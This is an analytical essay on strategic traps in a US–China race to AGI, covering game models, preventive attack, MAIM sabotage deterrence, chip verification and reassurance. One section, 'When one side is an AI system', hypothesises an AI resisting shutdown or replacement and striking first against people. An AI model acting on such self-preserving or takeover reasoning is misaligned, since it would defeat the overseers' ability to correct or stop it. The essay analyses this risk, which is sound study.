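| Leader's expected payoff | −6 | −186 |
| Follower's expected payoff | −20 | −200 |
| Gain from leading instead of following | 14 | 14 |
| Prize needed to make leading better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Prize needed to make deployment worthwhile in itself | 37.5 | 262.5 |

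When *D* is 100, a country deploys for any prize between 12.5 and 37.5, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region, because the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile rises while the prize needed to start a race stays the same.

*D* stops cancelling out if a country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 60 per cent chance. Leading is then worth an extra 20 when *D* is 100, and an extra 200 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". The countries most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to deploy, if each trusts its own system more than its rival's.

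Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But his nuclear case assumes that a country that waits survives because its rival is deterred, while his AI case assumes that the rival deploys if the country waits. His equations leave out the possibility that neither country deploys.

Suppose both countries get 0 if neither deploys, and each has an even chance of being first if both try. With the numbers in the table, the suicide region then becomes a stag hunt. When *D* is 100, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 46 per cent likely to deploy. When *D* is 1,000, that threshold rises to 96 per cent, so a worse catastrophe now favours restraint. Tan's result holds for countries that are already sure their rival will deploy. He defends this assumption by saying that acceleration is the default once a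 race is under way. He therefore disagrees with Abraham and colleagues mainly about whether a country can still expect its rival to stop.

The result also depends on the loser's share of the prize. If the follower in the example received 30 per cent, it would do slightly better than the leader, and neither country would want to go first. Tan assumes a share close to zero because he expects the winner to dominate the loser militarily and economically. A loser that still had a working nuclear deterrent, or that could copy the winner's technology, would keep a larger share.

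Tan also compares the leader and follower at a single moment, when the chance of safety is the same for both. Elsewhere in his model, that chance rises with time spent on safety research. If two years of research gave a system an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a third year would raise that to about 91 per cent under his formula. In the example with *D* at 100, the extra year turns an expected loss of 6 into an expected gain of 8. A country that knew it was at least a year ahead would do better to wait. Tan accepts this but warns that a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

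One of his two proposed remedies is a deposit that a country would have to post before deploying AGI and would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit should be twice *D*, since the catastrophe would hit both countries, and admits that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe. But his calculation assumes that the country loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If the country lost it for any uncertified deployment, as he proposes, a deposit of 40 instead of 200 would be enough in the example where *D* is 100. That is still more than the prize, and some authority would have to be able to take it from a great power.

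The other remedy is a treaty to share the prize. In the same example, removing the suicide region would require giving the follower 40 per cent of the prize, and the required share approaches half as *D* grows. Unlike a deposit, sharing weakens the motive to be first. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage could break the treaty after winning, and its rival would know this beforehand.

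Players in Tan's model can only deploy, so it doesn't show when one country would attack another. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. In the one-shot version of Root's game, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. When Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, cooperation becomes possible.

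### How likely is an attack?

Models of this kind show what countries would do given certain payoffs. To judge how likely war is, Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* developed a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analysed three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

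That finding implies that the leader is more likely to attack, as in the rocket experiment. A plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know what it had to lose and might have better weapons, while a country that was behind would be risking war based on a prediction.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a country would attack to stop a rival's project. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Rendall and his colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all, though it might start if it came to believe that the United States was.

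On the other side, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already fight over the island.

The fear of domination depends largely on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. It would have to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stopped every missile. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that nuclear powers could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right,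 a country that lost the race could still deter an attack, which would greatly weaken both the case for preventive war and Tan's assumption about the loser.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting what people could do. This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but not a reason to think a disarming strike is likely. More practically, they argue that leaders might still be quick to launch in a crisis if they wrongly feared such a strike, the same kind of mistake the armies of 1914 made.

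What leaders believe about AI may therefore matter as much as what it can do. RAND tested this in exercises where participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The newsletter Import AI argues that this creates a dilemma for AI experts, because convincing politicians that AI will be enormously powerful may make a preventive attack more likely. President Trump already speaks as if there were a first-mover advantage. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

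In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The attacks show that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets and can reach them. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state would launch a preventive attack, since Iran was already in a conflict and the buildings were in third countries. A Chinese strike on data centres in Virginia, by contrast, would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

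Some American analysts are also discussing strikes on China. One of them, Jacob Stokes, wrote in 2026 that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI before the United States, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. His proposal included preventive strikes before China had AGI. It is not evidence that the US government plans such an attack, but Chinese officials can read it, and it gives them a reason to expect an attack if China takes the lead.

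The timing of the danger would be hard to judge. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. The temptation to attack should be strongest in the middle two. CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Some governments might then miss the moment to attack, and others might wrongly think it had come.

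On this evidence, an attack out of the blue seems unlikely. It would be more likely during a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, when both sides already had forces on alert and one also feared losing the AI race.

### When one side is an AI system

Rendall and colleagues also describe a version in which people and an AI system fear each other. People worry that the system will gain power over them, and the system anticipates that they may shut it down. Each might then have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. This would be a Hobbesian trap only under fairly narrow conditions. The system would need goals that a shutdown would frustrate, and it would have to do better by cooperating with people than by defeating them. If it wanted resources that people need, the conflict would not come from fear. The trap also depends on the balance of power, because a weak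 system could not win and a superintelligent one might have nothing to fear from people and so no need to hurry. It is most plausible in between, when a system is strong enough to resist a shutdown but expects to lose that chance if it waits, for example because its developers are about to replace it.

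## Ways out of an AI trap: deterrence, verification and reassurance

A remedy for a Hobbesian trap has to reduce either the two states' doubt about each other or the advantage of striking first. In an AI race, it also has to address the trailing state's motive to attack before it falls further behind. The main proposals address different parts of this problem, and some interfere with each other.

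### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed the best-known remedy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would watch one another's leading AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. If no state could expect to finish such a project, none would have much reason to start one. A state that was behind would also have less to fear from the leader's future power, since it could stop the leader from gaining it.

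Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give "intelligence recursion" as the clearest trigger for sabotage. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. A state that achieved it might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or lose control of the resulting systems. Its rivals would respond in steps. They might first degrade a training run covertly, then move on to open cyberattacks, and then strike data centres or their power supply. After that, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show that they were serious and give the racing state a chance to stop.

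Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is believable because advanced AI is easy to damage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are hard to put underground because they are so large and produce so much heat. Most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their red lines, open their projects to inspection, and avoid protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

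MAIM is a standing threat of what strategists call preventive attack, because the target is a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Its name recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

### Would the threat work?

Progress in AI is gradual, so it may give rivals no signal as clear as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Fully autonomous research may well arrive in such steps. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI companies are already automating their researchers' work, although people remain important to it.

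In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that a state that waited for a recursion to begin would have almost no margin for error. Setting the red line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, is also difficult, because developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can keep growing after training.

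Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also say deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney similarly argues that Russian aircraft fly more cautiously near NATO territory than they would if NATO never shot anything down.

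Vague threats can clearly restrain the state that receives them, but the state making the threat may not know when to carry it out. NATO can risk letting one aircraft go, but a state that waits too long for proof of a recursion may lose its only chance to stop it. That state therefore has a reason to act on weak evidence, as the nervous governments do in Schelling's model of warning systems.

Evidence of a rival's progress may well be weak. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Proponents hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

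Sabotage might also fail to stop a determined state. Engineers monitor training runs closely and can restore an earlier version of a model if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but both continue at a slower pace. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

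In an earlier essay, Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller pointed out that a state that stops its project loses roughly as much as it would if a rival destroyed the project. It may therefore race and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can still be useful, because a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods.

An attack that delays a rival matters most when the race is close. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, a gap small enough that one successful attack could change who leads. The threat of attack is then a stronger deterrent, but the country that is behind also has a reason to sabotage its rival even if no recursion is under way.

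An attack could also lead to a wider war. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous because, as Delaney notes, China seems to have no long-range missiles that could hit the United States and that Washington would know to be non-nuclear.

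Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expects this, will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works roughly as its proponents describe. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

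### Does the threat create the fear?

Mazarr and his colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's research with near paranoia and would probably misread it. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked might also be able to block the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that states fearing for their survival would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. Known red lines and gradual escalation would at least make their behaviour easier to predict. This is a reasonable defence of discussing sabotage openly, but a weaker one of relying on it, because each side would have to keep the means of crippling the other ready for use.

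Those preparations would look much the same whether a government meant to deter an attack or launch one. Some would also be easy to lose. Secret access to a rival's network, for example, lasts only until the rival finds it, so a government that expected to lose its access in a crisis would have a reason to use it first. MAIM would then add a first-strike advantage to a situation where fear was already high.

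The two sides disagree less about what would make deterrence safer. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Abecassis would set the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these more easily than they can judge a model's abilities.

### What inspectors could check

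Schelling noted that a government can inspect its rival's weapons but not the rules the rival will follow in deciding to use them. He therefore wanted agreements to reduce each side's ability to surprise the other. In AI, inspectors could count and monitor chips. A state that broke an agreement would then need months to catch up, which would give its rivals time to respond.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the task into three parts: monitoring the chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote it, think the first two are technically feasible today. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared computations. If they were still unsure, they could shut the site down. New chips are easy to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost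 all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which searched only for large sites and has located just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million chips, and it attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. If an agreement covered all new chips, however, the hidden stock could not grow, so most of the searching would happen at the start.

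Some newer methods need less access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that monitors traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world to collect evidence of how the data centre uses its chips. This method cannot reveal undeclared data centres.

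Research is the hardest activity to verify. Scher cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so a secret project would eventually need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

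Many of Scher's 28 possible verification mechanisms depend on people. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and full-time auditors like the inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests inspections at short notice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at any site, though no member state has ever requested one. Such methods are practical while the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands. They will become less effective as AI systems take over the research, because an AI system is easy to copy and hard to find.

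Imperfect verification can make restraint the better choice. In Katzke and Futerman's second example, the United States holds back once the chance of China building superintelligence falls from 20 per cent to below 10 per cent. Inspectors could achieve this by finding and stopping more than half of such projects in time. A more suspicious government would need better inspection.

### When openness invites attack

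Baliga and Sjöström studied a weaker country that may have weapons of mass destruction and must decide whether to admit inspectors. If its stronger rival is afraid, proof that there are no weapons removes the rival's reason to attack. If the rival is greedy and only the possibility of such weapons deters it, the same proof makes an attack more likely. Refusing inspection keeps the rival unsure. This may alarm a fearful rival, but it can also keep the peace by deterring a greedy one, even if the weaker country has built no weapons.

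A country inspecting a rival's AI programme could likewise learn that the rival is weak, or further ahead than it had feared. It could also use a list of the rival's data centres to choose targets. Delaney suggests that labs could make MAIM more stable by stopping short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what they are doing. But weaker security would also make their models easier to steal.

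Inspections would be less risky if they revealed whether a country was complying without revealing how strong it was. Scher suggests having an AI system review a lab's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. Both sides would have to trust that the lab had submitted all the relevant code and that nobody could trick the reviewing system.

### What promises can do

Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking before deciding whether to attack can bring the chance of conflict close to zero, as long as leaders who would attack regardless are rare enough. Leaders in their model face no penalty for what they say and aren't bound by it. Even so, talk can work where every leader would attack without it. Most leaders want to keep the peace if the other side does, so they have a good reason to make their intentions clear. Talk can also separate the leaders who are closest to attacking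 from the rest, so that fear of them no longer spreads.

Promises of peace fail to reassure when committed aggressors are common. An aggressor gains most when his rival holds back, so he promises peace too. With the numbers used earlier for this game, a leader who hears such a promise but thinks there is a chance *q* that his rival will attack anyway should hold back only if his own cost of attacking exceeds 1 + 4*q*. If *q* is 2 per cent, a cost above 1.08 is enough. If *q* is 25 per cent, the cost has to exceed 2. Every leader whose cost is below that level then has reason to attack, which makes the others more afraid.

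Some promises about AI may hold even if no one can verify them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check how the other would act in a crisis, but neither would gain much by breaking the promise.

A promise not to exploit superintelligence is much harder to believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, that is, use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. Penalties that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once it was far more powerful, and a new government, or gaining such power, could change American intentions.

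Several ordinary ways of showing good faith fail for these reasons. An expensive gesture is weak evidence of good faith, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid being attacked while it finished its AI. Public promises work only if breaking them would hurt a government more than domination would benefit it, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary. A government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word, but they would have to be worth more to it than dominating the world. Tan's proposed deposit has the same problem.

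Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make trampling impossible. AI developers could train their systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help attack it, but nobody can yet make such refusals fully reliable. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without this safeguard, and that the safe system would not help build an unsafe successor.

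Reassurance is more promising when rivals are uncertain, as they probably would be. Suppose China thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI could provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance of China being trampled would be 12.5 per cent. If American promises and safeguards cut the last figure to 25 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 6 per cent. That reduction might be enough to stop China from risking nuclear war, even if it still distrusted the United States.

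How a country runs its own AI programme also affects how rivals interpret its promises. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They note that the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, which makes assurances of restraint harder to believe.

### Making it safer to fall behind

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that would reduce what a country could gain by attacking first. Inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, it calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not try to win the AI race or slow it down.

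Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines similar measures with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also protect critical infrastructure, keep the United States from falling far behind in AI, and preserve its ability to retaliate. He expects superintelligence to arrive too gradually and unevenly for any country to suddenly disarm another. If he is wrong, the ability to retaliate becomes much more important and much harder to preserve.

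Mazarr also suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening the sites where AI is developed. This would make sabotage harder, but it would undermine MAIM and verification. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret, heavily protected race would make panic more likely. A rival might reasonably see hidden data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, even if their owner only wanted to protect them from attack.

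Countries can avoid much of this problem by protecting their ability to retaliate while leaving AI projects open to inspection. They could, for example, keep submarines hard to find and nuclear command systems cut off from outside networks. Neither measure hides AI research, and a country can take both without trusting its rival. If Fearon is right about such countermeasures, a country that fell behind in AI would have much less reason to attack. It would still be in danger if its rival lost control of an unsafe system, and only restraint on AI development would reduce that risk.
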